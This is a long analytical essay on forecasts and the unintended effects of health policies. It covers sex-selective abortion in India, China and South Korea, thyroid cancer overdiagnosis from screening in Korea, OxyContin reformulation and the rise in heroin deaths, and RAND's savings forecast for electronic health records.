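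Before ultrasound, younger daughters in families with a first-born daughter were more likely than their brothers to die between the ages of one month and five years. The gap between girls' and boys' death rates was 2.17 percentage points larger than in families with a first-born son, and it disappeared after scanning spread. Parents began to breastfeed and vaccinate girls and boys more equally, which accounts for just over a third of the improvement. They also had fewer children while trying for a son, so each girl shared the household's money with fewer siblings. The researchers estimate that about 61,000 fewer girls died each year, roughly one for every five aborted. The deaths avoided do not reduce the number of girls aborted, because these were different girls.

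Anukriti and colleagues found that women's stated preference for sons did not predict who practised sex selection. They therefore found no sign that the parents who least wanted daughters were now having none, or that girls were being born mainly to parents who would have treated them well anyway. Sex selection was more common among wealthier and more educated families, so a growing share of Indian girls were born into poorer homes.

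Other researchers disagree about whether girls' survival improved. Luojia Hu and Analia Schlosser found that Indian girls became better nourished but no less likely to die. Anukriti and colleagues get the same result when they use fewer years of data and pool both kinds of family, which they think explains the difference. In China, a 2010 paper by Almond and others found that girls' deaths in the first month of life rose relative to boys' where ultrasound arrived, so the Indian benefit may not carry over to other countries.

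### Bans and the later course of the ratio

All three countries banned doctors from telling parents the sex of a fetus for non-medical reasons. The figures in the table are from Hindustan Times' *Mind The Gap*, with the Indian ones converted from girls per 1,000 boys.

| Country | High figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 116 (1990) | about 105 |
| China | 118 (mid-2000s) | 111 (2023–24) |
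| India | 114 (2016) | 108 (2023) |

American ethics panels had doubted that such bans would work. In 1979 a group at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, opposed sex selection but advised against outlawing the test, predicting that restrictions would be "ineffective and impossible to administer" and would lead to subterfuge. A presidential commission reached a similar conclusion in 1983. China's experience bore out these doubts. The sex ratio kept rising for about fifteen years after the country's 1989 ban, since both the scan and the abortion remained legal for other purposes and an operator could reveal the sex with a nod.

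South Korea enforced its ban, suspending the licences of doctors in Seoul in 1991, and the city's sex ratio fell from 117 to 113 within a year. The fall looks like an effect of the ban, but one city over one year is thin evidence, and attitudes were also changing. The national ratio had been normal for well over a decade when the Constitutional Court struck down the last of the restrictions in February 2024.

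A national ban, like the Medicare entitlement, usually leaves no region for comparison. India is a partial exception because the state of Maharashtra passed its own law several years before the national one of 1994. Arindam Nandi and Anil Deolalikar used this difference in timing and concluded that the national law had kept the shortage of girls from getting even worse. A ban can therefore have some effect even while the ratio of boys to girls is still rising.

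The newest Chinese figures suggest that the long decline in the sex ratio at birth has stopped. A magazine report, 南风窗's *“女孩也很好”，但新生男孩越来越多* (2026) ("Girls are fine too", but more and more newborns are boys), gives an official ratio of 108.3 boys per 100 girls for 2021 and 111.7 for 2024. It also says that the ratio hovered around 111 from 2019 to 2023, which does not fit the 2021 figure, so it is safer to conclude that the decline has stalled than that the ratio is rising again. Jiang Quanbao, a demographer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, calculated for the magazine what a ratio of 111 implies about sex-selective abortion. If the natural ratio is 106 and parents abort a share *x* of female fetuses because of their sex, then 106 ÷ (1 − *x*) = 111, and *x* is about 4.5 per cent.

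Prenatal sex selection has moved from ultrasound to blood tests. In December 2025 Chinese customs officers broke up a ring that had smuggled blood samples from more than 100,000 pregnant women out of the country for testing. China's 2020 census recorded 113 boys per 100 girls among first births, 107 among second births and 133 among third births. Jiang thinks that couples who have a third child despite the high cost often have a particular reason, and that contempt for girls has given way to a belief that daughters are fine so long as the family has one son.

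India's improvement is uneven, and part of it may come from more complete registration of births. Haryana, once the worst state, has recovered to 923 girls per 1,000 boys. In the south, where there had been little sign of sex selection, the ratio fell from 1,004 in 2007 to 947 in 2023 in Karnataka, and from 974 to 931 over the same period in Andhra Pradesh. In national surveys, the share of people wanting more sons than daughters fell from 33 per cent in 1998–99 to about 15 per cent in 2019–21.

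### Whether anyone foresaw South Korea's return to normal

Rinehart came closest to forecasting the Korean reversal, in a review that considered what would happen if girls became scarce. Rinehart asked whether their value would rise and lead couples to have more of them, restoring the balance, or whether old attitudes would sustain the preference for boys for generations, whatever the social cost. Rinehart did not answer this for any country. Westoff and Rindfuss did predict a return to balance, but for Americans who wanted a child of each sex, which most South Koreans did not want in 1990.

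The scarcity argument also does not fit the dates. South Korea's ratio had fallen to 109 by 2004, when the oldest girls born during the shortage were still in their teens and it had affected few men of marrying age. It seems more likely that sons had become much less useful to their parents, though parents may have looked ahead to their sons' marriage prospects. The Korea Times' *Why Koreans increasingly prefer daughters over sons* (2026) describes how couples stopped living with the husband's parents, working mothers turned to their own mothers for childcare, and inheritance law began to treat sons and daughters alike.

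In 1992, 58 per cent of South Koreans preferred sons and 10 per cent preferred daughters. In a 2024 Gallup International survey, 15 per cent preferred sons and 28 per cent preferred daughters, the highest figure for daughters among 44 countries. Parents have not started selecting girls, because if they had, the sex ratio at birth would have dropped below 105 boys per 100 girls.

A forecaster using South Korea as the precedent would have expected China's sex ratio at birth to fall as incomes rose and families stayed small. It fell for about fifteen years, then stayed at around 111 boys per 100 girls. The Population Reference Bureau (2013) warned that sex selection could emerge in Africa "in the not-too-distant future", but did not give a date or estimate how common it would become.

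## Thyroid cancer screening in South Korea

In 1999 the South Korean government began a national cancer screening programme. It did not cover the thyroid, a small gland at the front of the neck whose hormones control how fast the body uses energy. But clinics that already owned an ultrasound scanner could easily examine the neck as well, and many offered to do so for an extra $30 to $50, which patients paid themselves.

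Ahn, Kim and Welch (2014) reported in *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses in 2011 was 15 times the 1993 rate. The death rate from the disease had stayed about the same.

### From an optional scan to an operation

Clinics had a financial reason to offer the scan. H. Gilbert Welch, one of the three researchers, explains in The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening* that Korean doctors and hospitals earned a fee for each service. Thyroid nodules (lumps in the gland) are very common, so the scans led to many biopsies, in which a doctor draws out cells through a fine needle. At ten major hospitals, yearly thyroid scans almost doubled between 2001 and 2004, and needle biopsies almost quadrupled. Korea had no specific guideline on which nodules to investigate until 2010.

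Patients had heard for years that finding cancer early saves lives, and the scan was cheap and painless. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used a 2014 national survey in which 19 per cent of adults said they had received thyroid screening in the past two years. The share was 26 per cent in the richest fifth of the population and 12 per cent in the poorest. Women often had the scan along with a breast ultrasound.

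Surgeons then faced patients diagnosed with cancer. Pacific Standard's *Sometimes You Should Just Say No to Surgery* observes that it is hard to do nothing once somebody has found a cancer, even a microscopic one. Patients find this hard too. When Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, offered people with small thyroid tumours regular scans instead of surgery, few accepted.

### Overdiagnosis in a group of 1,000 people

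Overdiagnosis is the detection of a real disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. It differs from a false positive, in which the disease is absent. More than 90 per cent of Korean thyroid cancers are papillary, a type that often grows so slowly that the person dies of something else.

Suppose that 50 people in a group of 1,000 have small thyroid tumours that would never harm them. Another four have a thyroid cancer that will cause symptoms, and one of these four will die of it within ten years of diagnosis, whatever doctors do. Without scans, doctors diagnose only the four. If everyone has a scan, doctors also find 36 of the 50 harmless tumours.

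| | Without scans | With scans |
|---|---|---|
| People diagnosed | 4 | 40 |
| People overdiagnosed | 0 | 36 |
| Deaths from thyroid cancer within ten years | 1 | 1 |
| Patients who survive ten years | 75% | 97.5% |

The survival rate rises because 36 people who were never in danger now count as survivors. The death rate in the whole group is still one in 1,000. Doctors cannot tell which 36 patients they have overdiagnosed, so each of those patients has reason to believe the operation worked. More sensitive ways of finding tumours, including AI tools that read medical images, can also raise the survival rate without lowering the death rate.

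Survival rates also rise when doctors find a fatal cancer earlier but still can't cure it. A woman who notices a lump at 67 and dies at 70 has survived for three years after diagnosis. If a scan had found the cancer when she was 60 and she had still died at 70, she would have survived for ten.

National statistics can have the same problem. In January 2026 the South Korean health ministry announced that five-year survival for all cancers had risen from 54.2 per cent for patients diagnosed in 2001–05 to 73.7 per cent for those diagnosed in 2019–23. According to Asia Business Daily's *One in 19 Koreans Has Experienced Cancer*, the ministry credited early screening and treatment. Some of the improvement is probably real, but thyroid cancer grew from 3 per cent of new cancers in 1999 to 12 per cent in 2023, and that shift would have raised average survival even if no patient had lived longer.

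### Evidence that the extra cancers were mostly harmless

Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*, examined the hospital records of 5,796 patients diagnosed in 1999, 2005 or 2008. From 1999 to 2008, incidence (new diagnoses per year, adjusted for age) rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people. Tumours under 20 millimetres accounted for 94.4 per cent of the rise, and the median tumour shrank from 18 millimetres to 8. Tumours of 30 millimetres or more that doctors found because of symptoms did not become more common, as they should have if more Koreans had been developing dangerous thyroid cancers.

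The study attributed 66 per cent of the increase to tumours recorded as found through screening and 19 per cent to those recorded as found through symptoms. By 2008, however, the median tumour in the symptom group was only 9 millimetres across, which is usually too small for a patient to notice. Many of these diagnoses therefore probably began with a scan as well, and they are not clear evidence of a real rise in disease.

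The other result is harder to dismiss, because about 62 per cent of the increase was in cancers that had grown just outside the thyroid or reached nearby lymph nodes. Doctors usually take such spread as a sign of danger. Park and colleagues reply that more than a fifth of even the tumours under 10 millimetres had reached the lymph nodes, so this kind of spread must be common in slow-growing thyroid cancers. Cancers that had spread to distant organs hardly increased.

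The yearly counts from Kang and colleagues cover adults aged 20 and over. The complications are damage to the vocal cords or to the glands that control calcium. The researchers counted only patients who needed treatment for this damage more than a month after surgery.

| Year | New diagnoses | Patients with complications | Deaths from thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15,943 | 3,043 | 322 |
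| 2009 | 32,480 | 5,654 | 342 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 6,937 | 358 |
| 2015 | 25,165 | 4,294 | 331 |

Better treatment is unlikely to have kept deaths stable by offsetting a real increase in thyroid cancer. To offset a 15-fold rise, each patient's risk of dying would have had to fall to one-fifteenth of its former level, and Park and colleagues note that treatment had not greatly improved. They also point out that the only confirmed risk factor is ionising radiation, and Korea had no obvious new source of it apart from medical scans and treatments. About 60 per cent of the rise between 1999 and 2008 came in the last three years, which is very fast for a change in the underlying disease.

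The fall in diagnoses after 2012 is also a test of whether surgeons had been curing tens of thousands of dangerous cancers. If they had, deaths should have started to rise once doctors found fewer cancers. Thyroid cancer progresses too slowly for a rise to show within three years, but later studies found that the national death rate was still declining in the late 2010s.

Income also helps separate the two explanations. In 2012, doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer in 148 of every 100,000 people in the richest fifth and 85 in the poorest, yet the poorest fifth had the highest death rate. Kang and colleagues found that for lung cancer and stroke, for which Korea had no screening programme at the time, the poorest fifth had the most cases and the most deaths. Better care might explain why fewer rich patients died of thyroid cancer, but it would not explain why so many more of them had it.

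Scanning may still have saved some lives. The death rate fell from 1.0 per 100,000 adults in 2006–10 to 0.8 in 2011–15. *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) suggests that early detection may have contributed, since cancers with distant spread also became less common from 2010. If scanning caused the whole decline, it prevented roughly 75 deaths a year, while surgeons were operating on about 34,000 thyroid cancer patients a year. It probably prevented fewer, because the death rate had started to fall by 2004, before most of the increase in diagnoses. No randomised trial has confirmed a benefit from thyroid screening, according to *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review.

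The evidence for overdiagnosis is therefore strong, though the exact share of cancers that are overdiagnosed is uncertain. The International Agency for Research on Cancer studied 12 countries, including South Korea. According to the oncology website ecancer, the agency estimated that 50 to 90 per cent of thyroid cancers in women in high-income countries were overdiagnosed.

### What surgery did to patients

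Between 2005 and 2018, Korean doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer in 434,228 people. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, found that 391,879 of them had thyroid surgery, including 288,244 who had the whole gland removed. People without a thyroid must take replacement hormone for life. About 44 per cent of all the patients also received radioactive iodine, which destroys thyroid tissue left after surgery.

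Ahn, Kim and Welch cite insurance claims from more than 15,000 Koreans who had thyroid surgery. Two per cent had a paralysed vocal cord, which can permanently change the voice. Another 11 per cent had hypoparathyroidism, in which the small glands behind the thyroid no longer keep enough calcium in the blood. Many of these patients recover, but the rest need calcium and vitamin D for life. If half of the operations between 2005 and 2018 were for tumours that would never have made the patient ill, nearly 200,000 people had unnecessary surgery.

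### The warning of 2014

In 2014 a group of Korean doctors publicly criticised thyroid screening, and newspapers and broadcasters covered their criticism. *South Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic" – Turning the Tide* (Ahn and Welch, 2015) reported that thyroid cancer operations fell by 35 per cent within a year.

The publicity cannot explain the whole decline, since diagnoses had peaked in 2012. Oh and colleagues suggest that the fall began with a new Korean guideline, which from 2010 advised doctors not to biopsy most nodules under 5 millimetres. They also raise the possibility that years of scanning had left fewer undiscovered tumours to find.

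Kang and colleagues counted 3 per cent fewer diagnoses in 2013 than the year before, followed by yearly falls of 25 per cent in 2014 and 21 per cent in 2015. The small early fall fits the guideline, because the number of people having scans was still rising. The abrupt drop in 2014 fits the publicity much better than a dwindling stock of tumours, which should have produced a gradual decline. Between 2013 and 2015 the rate of diagnosis fell by 47 per cent in the richest fifth of the population and 38 per cent in the poorest. These patterns are only suggestive, because the warning reached the whole country at once.

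Kim and colleagues worry that doctors may now be missing dangerous cancers. The death rate from thyroid cancer rose from 0.76 per 1,000 patients per year of follow-up among those diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Some of this increase arose because doctors diagnosed fewer harmless tumours, which leaves the remaining patients sicker on average and raises the death rate per patient even if no more people die. But diagnoses fell by a little under half, which would only about double the rate, and the rate more than tripled.

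Short follow-up probably explains part of the rest. Patients with advanced cancer tend to die soon after diagnosis, and the researchers followed patients diagnosed in 2018 for less than two years. Patients diagnosed in 2015–18 died at a similar rate in their first year to those diagnosed in 2005–11. The data do not include how advanced each cancer was, so some cancers may have been missed.

Surgeons have also become more cautious. The share of patients who had no thyroid operation rose from 8 per cent in 2012 to 15 per cent in 2018. In 2018, more than half of the operations removed only part of the gland. An expert committee convened by South Korea's National Cancer Center does not recommend routine thyroid ultrasound for healthy people. In its 2015 guidelines, the American Thyroid Association advised against biopsy of nodules under 1 centimetre and suggested monitoring as an alternative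 to surgery for very-low-risk cancers.

Diagnoses have nevertheless partly recovered. *Epidemiological Trends, Inter-Cancer Correlations, and Incidence Projections for 61 Cancer Types* (Jung and Jung, 2026) reports 35,440 new cases in 2023, compared with about 25,000 in 2015 and 3,407 in 1999. Thyroid cancer is again the country's most common cancer. Adjusted to the age structure of Korea's 2020 population, incidence rose from 9.8 per 100,000 in 1999 to 68.9 in 2023. (Park and colleagues adjusted to a younger population, so their rates are lower.) Jung and Jung project 37,766 cases for 2028 by extending past trends, but when they tested their method on earlier years, its one-year-ahead forecasts for thyroid cancer were wrong by 14 per cent on average.

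### What autopsies had already shown

Pathologists had known for decades that many people die with an undetected thyroid cancer. A Finnish study published in 1985 put the share at about 35 per cent. *Iodine intake as a risk factor for thyroid cancer*, a review, reports that a later Hungarian study found about 5 per cent, and notes that such figures depend partly on how pathologists section and examine the gland.

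South Korea had roughly 35 million adults. If 5 per cent of them carried a hidden tumour, there were 1.75 million tumours to find, and if 35 per cent did, there were more than 12 million. Even the lower figure is over 500 times the number of cases diagnosed in 1999, so anyone who knew these figures could have predicted that widespread scanning would cause a large rise in diagnoses. The size and timing of the rise were much harder to predict, because they depended on how many clinics would sell a scan that the national programme did not include, and on how many small nodules doctors would biopsy.

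More evidence appeared while diagnoses were still rising. In 2003, Japanese doctors published a trial in which they monitored patients with very small papillary cancers instead of operating. In 2006, Louise Davies and Welch attributed a smaller American rise in thyroid cancer largely to better detection. So ignorance explains only part of what happened in Korea. Merton's "imperious immediacy of interest" may explain some of the rest, since clinics earned money from each scan and biopsy. Oh and colleagues say that most Korean doctors who treated thyroid cancer saw no evidence for opposing screening. In 2014, the Korean Thyroid Association's journal published an article called "A refutation against unfounded reports on thyroid cancer".

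## Tamper-resistant OxyContin and the rise in heroin deaths

In 2010 the American drug company Purdue Pharma made OxyContin harder to misuse. OxyContin, which Purdue launched in 1996, is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone. Each tablet holds a large dose and releases it over 12 hours. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) at first believed that slow release would make the drug less attractive to people looking for a high, and they allowed Purdue to claim this on the label. But anyone who crushed the original tablet could swallow, snort or inject the whole 12-hour dose at once.

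Purdue's new tablet was hard to crush or dissolve. The FDA approved it in April 2010, and in August the company stopped shipping the old one. In a national household survey, the share of people who reported misusing OxyContin fell by about 40 per cent between 2010 and 2014. Misuse here means taking the drug without a prescription or only for the feeling it gives.

In September 2020, FDA advisers reviewed Purdue's follow-up studies and voted 20 to 7 that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. They were not persuaded that it had reduced the overall risk, since people can still swallow several tablets. The survey does not contradict them, because people who give up OxyContin may still misuse another opioid.

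### Comparing states by earlier misuse

The US rate of deaths involving heroin rose from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014, after changing little for about a decade. The timing alone is weak evidence that tamper-resistant OxyContin caused the rise, because governments were also acting against opioid misuse in other ways. Florida, for example, was closing "pill mills", clinics that sold opioids freely.

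Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, used difference-in-differences to isolate the effect of the new tablet. The tablet reached every state at once, so they ranked states by how common OxyContin misuse had been between 2004 and 2009. The rate ranged from 0.26 per cent of people aged 12 and over in Illinois to 1.15 per cent in Rhode Island.

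Before 2010, states with high and low OxyContin misuse had almost the same heroin death rates and the same trends. Starting in 2011, heroin deaths rose faster in states where misuse had been higher, and the gap was still widening in 2013, when the data end.

For each extra percentage point of OxyContin misuse before the change, a state's misuse rate fell by an estimated 0.8 points more afterwards, and its heroin deaths rose by an estimated 2.5 more per 100,000 by 2013. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives about 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage-point fall in misuse. Few states could have had a fall that large, since the average misuse rate was only about 0.57 per cent. For a more realistic comparison, Rhode Island's earlier misuse rate was 0.89 points higher than Illinois's, which implies that heroin deaths rose by about 2.2 per 100,000 more in Rhode Island.

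Several checks support a causal reading. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict a rise in heroin deaths after accounting for OxyContin misuse, so a broad crackdown on opioids is a poor explanation. The result held without Florida. Heroin prices did not fall further in the more exposed states, and cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached much the same conclusion with a different method, looking for the month when each trend changed. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. Heroin deaths rose more in places where heroin and opioids had been easier to get. They calculated that one heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new tablet prevented.

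Alpert and colleagues also found no net effect on total overdose deaths, but their estimates are imprecise. Opioid deaths had been rising faster in high-misuse states before 2010, which makes the later change hard to isolate. The data are compatible with a modest rise or fall in the total.

Neither study follows individual people, so Alpert and colleagues cite a survey in which Theodore Cicero and Matthew Ellis asked 153 OxyContin users how they had responded to the new tablet. A third said they had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 per cent of those had gone to heroin. That is about 35 people, from a sample that was not random, so the survey confirms that some users switched to heroin but does not show how common this was nationally.

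### The 80 per cent figure

The study attributes up to 80 per cent of the national rise in heroin mortality between 2010 and 2013 to the new tablet. The researchers used their estimates to predict how much heroin deaths would have risen in a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin before 2010. They predicted a rise of 21 per cent, compared with the actual national rise of 101 per cent, and attributed the difference to the new tablet.

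Every state had some misuse, even Illinois, so the calculation extends a straight line past the end of the data, and the researchers call it an extrapolation in a footnote. The relationship may not be linear at very low levels of misuse. The method also assumes that the new tablet would have had no effect in a state with no misuse. If heroin dealers who gained customers in one state then expanded into its neighbours, that assumption is wrong and the true share is larger.

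There is also a problem with the arithmetic. The researchers attribute 1.10 heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013 to the new tablet, but their introduction describes the rise from 2010 to 2013 as threefold rather than 101 per cent. If the rate tripled from 1.0, it rose by 2.0, and 1.10 is 55 per cent of that. It seems safer to say that the new tablet may explain half or more of the rise.

### Whether heroin was already on its way

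Wilson Compton and colleagues argued in a 2016 review that the new tablet and other policies were not the main drivers of the heroin epidemic, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010. Heroin had also become much cheaper. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions to the Overdose Epidemic* cites a study in which the inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram fell from $1,368 in 1993 to $688 in 2008.

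Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths had been rising slowly since 2007, but reply that this does not explain why they began rising so much faster in 2010, or why the change was larger where people had misused OxyContin more. The two accounts are partly compatible, because cheap heroin gave people something to switch to. Without it, the tamper-resistant tablet might have caused far fewer deaths.

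Lundstrom, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, point out that most opioid tablets shipped to West Virginia between 2006 and 2014 were hydrocodone or generic oxycodone. They tested which date best marked the shift from prescription to illicit opioids in the state's overdose deaths. The third quarter of 2011, when total shipments peaked, fitted better than the release of the new OxyContin a year earlier.

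Two dates only a year apart are hard to distinguish in quarterly figures from one state, and there was no comparison group. The West Virginia result does not explain why heroin deaths rose more in states with more OxyContin misuse. But it is a good reason to think that the new tablet was one of several cuts in supply that pushed people towards heroin, and that studies of OxyContin alone may overstate the tablet's role.

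### After 2013

Alpert and colleagues suggested that the new tablet's effects might improve in the long run. People already dependent on opioids might switch to heroin, but fewer people would start misusing OxyContin, and eventually there would be fewer users to switch.

Two of the same researchers later found the opposite. In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2021) followed the more and less exposed states for longer and concluded that the reformulation had spurred illicit drug markets to grow and change, including a move from heroin to fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid. People who had switched from pills to illegal drugs were still buying from dealers when the dealers changed what they sold. This finding is less secure than the break in 2011 because, over a longer period, more causes other than the reformulation can make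 the two groups of states differ.

The hoped-for fall in new users is also in doubt. Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates*, cite a study that found no significant effect of the reformulation on how many people started using heroin or on overall misuse of prescription painkillers. The finding counts against the long-run benefit, but it is also hard to reconcile with a large switch to heroin.

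Zhao and Sun looked for effects beyond overdoses, comparing states in the same way with data up to 2019. Arrests for drug violations and thefts of motor vehicles rose more in states where misuse had been more common. They suggest that some people stole to pay for heroin. They also tested child maltreatment and the use of food pantries, but neither is among the effects they report. The study tested at least eight outcomes. If the new tablet had affected none of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 per cent threshold would be about one in three. The extra drug arrests fit the other evidence, but the extra car thefts need confirmation.

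### What regulators and the company expected

When the FDA approved the new tablet in April 2010, its director for pain drugs, Bob Rappaport, said that it "may provide only an incremental advantage", according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA Approves New Formulation for OxyContin*. The agency correctly predicted less snorting and injecting, and correctly warned that people could still take too many tablets by mouth. I.M. Matters (2010), a publication of the American College of Physicians, reports that the agency also required Purdue to study how far the new tablet reduced abuse and misuse.

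The FDA's outside advisers had already considered one kind of substitution, from the new tablets to the old ones. Psychiatric News reports that in May 2008 they rejected an earlier application, partly because Purdue planned to keep selling the highest doses in the old, crushable form. Purdue then proposed to replace every dose, and in September 2009 the advisers voted 14 to 4 in favour, with one abstention. The FDA's *Summary Minutes* (2009) record concerns that children might swallow a tablet by accident and that marketing might exaggerate the improvement. The minutes do not mention heroin, but they are brief and could have left out a passing remark.

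Purdue's planning for tamper-resistant OxyContin was mostly about patents. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (DiMario, Knight and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 80 internal documents. In January 2004 a court ruled that Purdue could not enforce its OxyContin patents, which opened the way for a cheap generic version. The consulting firm McKinsey then advised Purdue to cut most of its research but keep working on a tamper-resistant OxyContin, with projected peak sales of about $2.9 billion. Purdue slowed the project after winning its appeal in 2006, then revived it when federal oversight tightened. The archive is incomplete, so it does not rule out that someone at Purdue considered the effect on heroin use.

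Another opioid painkiller, Talwin, had set a precedent. In 1982 its maker added naloxone, which blocks the effect of opioids, so that people would stop injecting the drug. Misuse fell steeply, and officials credited the new formula. In the late 2000s researchers cited Talwin as evidence that tamper-resistant opioids could reduce misuse. But as DiMario and colleagues note, cheaper heroin was also spreading in the 1980s, and it is unclear how much of the fall was due to people switching to it.

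### What the economics of substitution could have predicted

Economists would have expected some people to switch to heroin. When a product becomes more expensive or harder to use, demand for its close substitutes rises. The new tablet was harder to misuse, and heroin acts on the body in much the same way as oxycodone. In surveys, between 50 and 85 per cent of recent heroin users said they had misused prescription opioids first. The direction of the change in heroin use was therefore predictable in 2010.

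The size of the rise in heroin use could not be predicted from theory alone. It depended on the cross-price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the use of one product when the price of another rises by one per cent. This elasticity has to be estimated from data, and it varies with how easily people can find a dealer.

Theory could not even give the direction of the change in total deaths. Let *p* be the yearly risk of death for someone who misuses the pill and *h* the risk for someone who uses heroin. Suppose that a share *s* of the people who give up the pill take up heroin and the rest stop using drugs. Each person who gives up the pill then removes a risk of *p* and adds, on average, a risk of *s* × *h*. Total deaths rise if

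*s* > *p* ÷ *h*.

If heroin were four times as deadly as the pill, deaths would rise once more than a quarter of those people switched to it. A regulator would have needed good estimates of both the share who would switch and how much deadlier heroin was. This calculation also leaves out people who never start misusing opioids because the pill is harder to crush, and any later change in what dealers sell.

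Evidence soon emerged that people were switching from OxyContin to heroin. In July 2012 Cicero and colleagues published survey results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The share of respondents who had recently used OxyContin to get high fell from 47.4 to 30.0 per cent, while heroin use nearly doubled, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Citeline's *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Formulation Has Addicts Switching To Heroin* adds that Purdue's own monitoring had found more heroin-related calls to poison centres. The FDA nevertheless kept encouraging companies to develop abuse-deterrent opioids and issued final guidance on them in 2015. In a later summary of their research, Evans and colleagues counted five states with laws requiring insurers to cover such drugs, and 15 more where legislators had proposed them.

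## Electronic health records and AI note-taking

While the FDA was promoting abuse-deterrent opioids, the US government was paying doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic health records. These systems keep a patient's notes, test results and prescriptions on a computer instead of on paper. Many also warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations and help staff prepare bills.

In 2005, 15 to 20 per cent of American doctors' offices and 20 to 25 per cent of hospitals had an electronic medical record system. That year Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, estimated in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* that the country could save more than $81 billion a year, or nearly 5 per cent of national health spending, if nearly all of them had one.

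### How RAND reached 81 billion dollars

The researchers collected published measurements of savings from existing systems, for example on transcribing dictated notes. They scaled these savings up to the whole country and simulated adoption over fifteen years, until 90 per cent of providers had a system. Reported savings varied widely, so the simulation drew values from a range of results, and the researchers gave the average.

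| Source of saving | $ billion a year at 90% adoption |
|---|---|
| Shorter hospital stays | 34.7 |
| Nurses' time | 13.7 |
| Drugs for outpatients | 11.0 |
| Other efficiency savings | 18.0 |
| Fewer harmful drug reactions | 4.5 |
| Total | 81.9 |

When a study had found no benefit, or had found harm, the researchers attributed this to poor implementation. For example, one team had reported that computerised prescribing increased medication errors, but the researchers assumed that a carefully designed system would not. Their model therefore largely excluded the possibility that ordinary hospitals would implement the systems badly. They also left out some possible savings, such as lower malpractice costs, so they did not regard their figure as a best case.

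The paper stated its main assumption, that providers would adopt connected systems widely and use them effectively, and described its savings estimates as "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen".

Cerner, General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, Johnson & Johnson and Xerox sponsored the work. Cerner and General Electric sold electronic record systems. An independent committee guided the project, and sponsorship does not make the arithmetic wrong, but some sponsors stood to gain from the generous interpretation of negative studies.

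Hillestad and colleagues also expected the way Americans pay for care to discourage providers from buying the systems. Insurers would keep most of the savings, while providers would pay for the systems and then lose income as patients spent less time in hospital. The researchers' savings estimate did not account for providers who bought the software and used it to bill for more.

### The subsidies of 2009 and the reassessment of 2013

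Congress passed the HITECH Act in February 2009 as part of an economic stimulus law. Medicare and Medicaid paid doctors and hospitals tens of billions of dollars under the act to adopt certified electronic records and use them in specified ways.

Kellermann and Jones (2013) write in *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information* that the 2005 article "helped energize federal efforts" to spread the technology. Both worked at RAND, so this is the organisation's own view of its influence. In 2004, President George W. Bush had set a goal of electronic records for most Americans, so the forecast probably strengthened a policy already under way.

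Kellermann and Jones reported that quality and efficiency were only marginally better, if that, and that the forecast had not come true. They then checked each of its conditions:

- About 40 per cent of doctors and 27 per cent of hospitals had at least a basic system.
- Competing systems could not exchange records. A bank card works in any bank's machine, but these records were more like a frequent-flier card, useful with one company.
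- Doctors found the software hard to use, perhaps because they were not the vendors' main customers.
- Most insurers still paid a fee for each service, and many vendors designed their products mainly to support documentation and billing.

RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information* (2013), a press release, compares the promised savings with an $800 billion rise in annual health spending. That comparison is weak evidence about whether the records saved money, because spending might have risen faster without them. The 2005 model estimated savings of $59 billion in the tenth year of adoption, about 2 per cent of spending in 2013. A saving of that size would be hard to detect in a total that had grown by 40 per cent.

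Kellermann and Jones blamed the missing savings on how the systems were designed and used. They defended their colleagues' analysis and wrote that the benefits should arrive once its conditions are met. This defence makes the forecast almost impossible to refute, since any shortfall can be attributed to unmet conditions. A conditional forecast helps a government decide what to subsidise only if somebody also estimates how likely the conditions are to be met. The 2005 paper gave no such estimate, although it noted that strong competition on cost and quality was mostly absent from American health care. Nearly every American hospital has since adopted electronic records, so slow adoption can no longer explain missing savings in hospitals.

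### Hours at the screen

Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (2026), measured how long clinicians at five American academic medical centres spent using electronic records. Clinicians who later adopted an AI scribe had been spending 7.4 hours in the record for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. That included 2.7 hours writing notes, and about 3.5 of the 7.4 hours fell outside scheduled hours. Doctors also wrote notes before electronic records, on paper, so these figures don't show how much of the burden computers added.

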